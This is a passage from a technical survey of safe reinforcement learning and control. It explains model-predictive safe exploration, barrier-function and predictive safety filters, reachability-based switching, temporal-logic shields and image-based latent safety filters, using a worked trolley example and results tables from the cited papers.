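Koller adapted the argument to learned dynamics with several of the researchers behind the growing region of attraction. In the algorithm of Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, named SafeMPC, the engineer supplies a rough model, a backup policy and a safe set that the backup never leaves. A Gaussian process (GP) learns the rough model's error. The algorithm then predicts a tube of ellipsoids that contains the coming states. If no point of an ellipsoid is farther than $l$ from its centre, the next one has to allow for an extra error of

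$$\beta\sigma + L_g\,l + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,l^2$$

The first term is the GP's error band at the centre. The second covers how much the learned error can change between the centre and the edge, and the third covers the curvature of the rough model. Wide ellipsoids therefore grow faster. SafeMPC counters this by planning with a feedback rule that pushes the system back towards the centre.

A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid fits within the limits and the last one lies in the safe set. For the trolley, an ellipsoid centred at 0.9 metres that extends 0.12 metres either way would fail. When SafeMPC finds no acceptable plan, it continues the previous one and switches to the backup policy when that plan ends. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its limits for as long as it runs. This is a joint guarantee over all steps, unlike ActSafe's limit on expected cost.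 It holds even when model errors persist from step to step, but it requires a correct bound on the RKHS norm of the rough model's error.

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, starting with 25 measurements from the safe set. They compared horizons of one to five steps, and four steps gave the most information. The pendulum could barely leave the safe set with a one-step horizon, and with five steps the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit back into the set. The error band had the usual fixed width of two standard deviations, so the theorem does not apply to the experiment. The safe set was also a conservative approximation of the true region of attraction, which would be unknown for a new machine.

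The extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds a task in which a cart must carry an upright pole to a point 0.4 metres before the end of its rail. Planning a safe return takes only a few steps, but judging progress on the task takes many more, so the controller makes two plans that share their first action. The comparison method makes only the longer plan, with approximate chance constraints. Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes.

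| Length of the task plan | Failures, task plan only | Failures, with a two-step safety plan | Final loss, task plan only | Final loss, with the safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The loss averages include only successful episodes. With 15 steps, safety barely reduced performance. The comparison method failed with short plans because it met problems that the plans did not predict, and with long plans because the solver often found no solution and the controller had no backup action. Even if the 48 episodes were independent, seeing no failures would only show that the failure rate is below about 6%.

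### Exploring without going back

SafeMPC can collect informative data, but there is no proof that it will learn enough to perform well. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that their algorithm SageDynX will. SageDynX also never has to reset the machine.

Each plan has to satisfy the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, it should also pass through a state where the uncertainty is large. If that optimistic model is wrong, the real system may never reach the state, but the agent can learn from the difference between the real and predicted states. The formula for compounding errors bounds this difference while the model is accurate. With $L = 1.05$, a one-step error of at most 0.002 and noise of at most 0.001, the bound after 20 steps is about 0.1. If the trolley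 ends up farther than that from the predicted state, the model was wrong by more than 0.002 somewhere on the way, and the agent now has a measurement from that place.

SageDynX replans as soon as it has an informative measurement. It keeps a path back to the safe set but doesn't have to take it. It stops exploring when a pessimistic estimate of the best return comes close enough to an optimistic one, so it can ignore parts of the dynamics that don't matter for the task. With high probability, it stays within all limits and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of measurements.

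The theorem covers return only over a finite horizon, and only for policies that the agent can reach through an unbroken range of safe ones. It assumes that the noise is bounded and that the agent already knows the dynamics accurately inside the safe set. The amount of data required can grow exponentially with the horizon if $L$ is above 1.

Simulations of a racing car and of a drone disturbed by aerodynamic effects compared SageDynX with a method that did not learn and one that explored first and pursued the task later, much as ActSafe does. Averaged over ten seeds, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as either method, measured relative to a controller that knew the dynamics. Computing one plan for the car took 32 milliseconds on a laptop, fast enough for real-time control.

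### Filters that change an action as little as possible

MPC takes the place of the policy. A *safety filter* leaves the policy in charge and changes an action only when it has to. The barrier-function version solves

$$\min_a\; (a - a_{\text{req}})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,a) \ge -k\,h(x)$$

where $a_{\text{req}}$ is the action the policy requests. For the trolley moving forward, this just caps the force. At 0.6 metres and 0.8 metres per second, with $h = 0.08$ and a decay rate of $k = 1$, the cap is −0.9, as before. If the policy requests an acceleration of +0.5 m/s², the filter brakes at 0.9 m/s² instead. A request to brake at 0.95 passes unchanged. If the policy keeps requesting +0.5, the filter brings the trolley to a stop at about 0.99 metres.

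This takes very little computation, but $h$ is difficult to find for a complicated machine. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) replaces $h$ with a plan. Its *predictive safety filter* solves the MPC problem with a different objective. It looks for a plan that ends in the terminal set and whose first action is as close as possible to the requested one. If no such plan exists, the filter follows the rest of the previous plan.

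A third design is based on *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which Akametalu and colleagues combined with a GP model in 2014. The filter lets every action through until the trolley nears the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, then switches to the safest action. It decides when to switch by comparing the smallest future margin $W$, which here equals $h$, with a threshold.

| Filter, at 0.6 m and 0.8 m/s with +0.5 requested | Acceleration applied (m/s²) |
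|---|---|
| Barrier function, $k = 1$ | −0.9 |
| Predictive, 9 steps or more | −0.5 |
| Predictive, 8 steps | −1 |
| Predictive, 7 steps | No plan exists |
| Switching, threshold 0.10 | −1 |
| Switching, threshold 0.05 | +0.5, after which the trolley can't stop in time |

With a nine-step plan, the predictive filter can brake gently now and hard later, and still stop the trolley exactly at the mark. With eight steps, only full braking stops the trolley within the plan. In the last row, one step at +0.5 takes $W$ from 0.08 to −0.04, so a switching filter with a threshold below 0.08 would intervene too late.

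Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for model error by tightening the limits along the plan. At step $i$ they are tighter by a fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}}$$

where $\rho$ describes how quickly feedback can shrink a deviation. In their simulated test, a pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.99$ and 20 steps, the limits at the end of the plan were 38% tighter, close to the 40% that would apply if feedback did nothing. The plan also had to stay where the model was confident. A simple policy search learned the swing-up in eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same search broke the limits.

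They prove that any amount of tightening keeps the system safe if the model error is small enough, but they do not say how small. For the pendulum, they chose the tightening by simulation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem, which always has a solution because it allows violations of the limits but penalizes them, and use it to steer the system back to where the filter works.

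### Shields for logical rules

A filter that receives only position and speed cannot enforce the rule that the trolley must press the button before it passes the gate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a *shield* from a rule written in temporal logic. Their examples include a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

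They combine the rule's automaton with a coarse model of the environment and treat the result as a game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment chooses the worst outcome that the model allows. The program works backwards from the states that break the rule:

$$B_0 = \{\text{rule broken}\}, \qquad B_{i+1} = B_i \cup \{s : \text{every action can lead into } B_i\}$$

Once the set stops growing, an agent that starts outside it can avoid it forever. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead into the set. For the trolley, the set contains states in which the trolley is near the closed gate and moving too fast to stop, as long as the coarse model includes speed.

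The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. Correction works even with learners that cannot restrict their choice to a list. Either way, the rule holds from the first trial, however badly the agent has learned. The coarse model can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule, which keeps the computation small, but it has to include everything relevant that the real environment might do. For example, if the trolley can roll farther than it can in the model, the shield will let it hit the gate.

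To handle unknown dynamics, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a range for each transition probability from earlier data, and the shield uses the worst value in every range. It also keeps a budget for the probability of breaking the rule. Suppose the budget is 0.10, and an action has a probability between 0.02 and 0.08 of making failure certain. The shield allows the action but leaves a budget of only about 0.022 for the rest of the run, since $0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.022$ is about 0.10. For another action, the best estimate is 0.07 but the range extends to 0.12. A shield that used only the best estimate would allow this action, but the robust shield lets the agent choose it at most 83% of the time, and only if the alternative carries no risk.

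The budget removes a weakness of permissive schedulers, which had to ban safe policies because they could not take earlier choices into account. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under the learned probability ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, which they do with high confidence, those policies are also safe on the real system. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates sometimes broke the safety requirement. The agent still needs initial data, for example from a simulator or past runs.

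### Filters that work from images

A robot with a camera has no measured positions to put into a barrier function. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore carries out the reachability calculation on the latent states $z$ of a world model. A classifier trained on labelled images gives the margin to failure, $l(z)$. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the smallest future margin under the safest actions:

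$$V(z_t) = \min\big\{\,l(z_t),\; \max_a V(z_{t+1})\,\big\}$$

As *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the method, the user sets a threshold for this value, as in the switching filter. The advantage is that failure can be defined with examples instead of a formula. Such filters have been used to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, whether a learned policy or a person was controlling it. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user can change what counts as a failure during operation by supplying an image of the new failure. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to a real walking robot, a Unitree G1 that has to avoid obstacles.

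Learning $V$ gives only an approximation, so these filters lose the proof that comes with exact reachability. They also depend on futures imagined by the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example in which the imagined robot enters a region missing from the training data. The world model then places it in a safe state far from the failure, so the filter classifies the action as harmless. Missing information also causes errors, as with the wax, whose temperature barely shows in ordinary images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder can predict its own next latent state well while discarding every unstable part of the system's motion. If a safe and a dangerous state share one latent state, the filter cannot distinguish them.

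In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding a filter to an existing image-based policy. They left the policy and its world model unchanged and trained a small network to recognise dangerous plans from the predicted latent states. If the network raises no alarm, the program sends the plan directly to the robot. Otherwise, it evaluates up to 385 variations and picks the one closest to the original plan that raises no alarm. "Safe arrival" in the table means reaching the goal without a violation.

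| Simulated task | Violations, policy alone | Violations, with the filter | Safe arrivals, policy alone | Safe arrivals, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a doorway | 21.5% | 2.3% | 75.5% | 88.2% |
| Jointed arm | 84.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% | 50.2% |
| Unseen mazes | 50.0% | 8.6% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Moving a cube | 2.3% | 1.1% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Pushing a block | 16.5% | 15.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

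The filter helped a lot with navigation but hardly at all with pushing, where the robot has to touch some things and avoid others. The arm still broke its limits in more than a third of runs. The risk network detected 79% to 96% of dangerous plans, depending on the task. It could distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones only when it received predicted future states, because all the plans start from the same image.

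### Filtering a policy or training it to be safe

A safety filter is separate from the task, whereas a policy with safety built in must be trained and checked again for each new task. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that their filter could work with any learning algorithm, or even a student driver, and that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well.

Deng and colleagues also tried retraining the policy to avoid risk instead of using the filter. On the cube task this worked better, with violations in 0.6% of runs compared with 1.1% for the filter. With the jointed arm it worked much worse than the filter. Violations fell only to 74% of runs, and the arm reached its goal in 48% of runs instead of 82%, while with the filter it still reached the goal in 80%.

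However, filters take computing time during operation. In the mazes, the slowest 5% of decisions took Deng and colleagues' program at least 196 milliseconds, about twice the trolley's time step. Searching only after an alarm reduced total computing time by 18% to 70% compared with searching at every step, and both methods produced the same actions in 1,968 paired runs.

The closest safe action can also be a bad one. In an example from *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, an agent at position 0 can move left, stay or move right. The largest reward is on the left, which is off limits, and a smaller one is on the right. The policy always selects left, the filter substitutes the nearest safe action, which is to stay, and the agent never gets any reward. The cart controller's two coupled plans avoid this because the controller searches for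 the best action that still allows a return to safety.

Deng and colleagues had the same problem when their robot stalled in front of walls. If a policy commands speed $v$ straight into a wall, stopping changes the action less than turning aside. They added a penalty for changing the speed, so that sliding along the wall at $v/2$ is penalized less than stopping. Stalls in the mazes fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per episode and safe arrivals rose from 72% to 76%, but violations also rose, from 7.6% to 9.1%.

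A filter can also hamper learning. It keeps the agent out of places where the model is uncertain, which is where new data would help most. Prajapat and colleagues also point out that filters and shields usually lose the optimality guarantees of the algorithm they protect. Training the policy with the filter switched on helps, because the agent can then learn which of its requests the filter changes. The agent has to record the action that the motor carried out rather than the one it requested. Otherwise the model would learn from the trolley's −0.9 that a forward push slows the trolley down.

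But training a policy together with a filter makes the policy depend on the filter. A policy that always outputs +0.5 never passes the mark while the filter is on, so it can stay safe without learning to brake, and it will crash if someone removes the filter. SOOPER's training discourages this reliance on the backup, and with other filters a designer could penalize the agent for each correction.

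A filter can fail if its model is wrong. For example, a barrier filter that assumes a mass of 1 kilogram lets a 1.25-kilogram trolley, starting at 0.6 metres and 0.8 metres per second, run 6 centimetres past the mark. Full braking from that state would already be too late, so the filter should have intervened sooner. A policy trained in the same model will also brake too late, and the filter will not correct it. A filter based on a braking distance measured separately on the track would be cruder, but it would catch this mistake.
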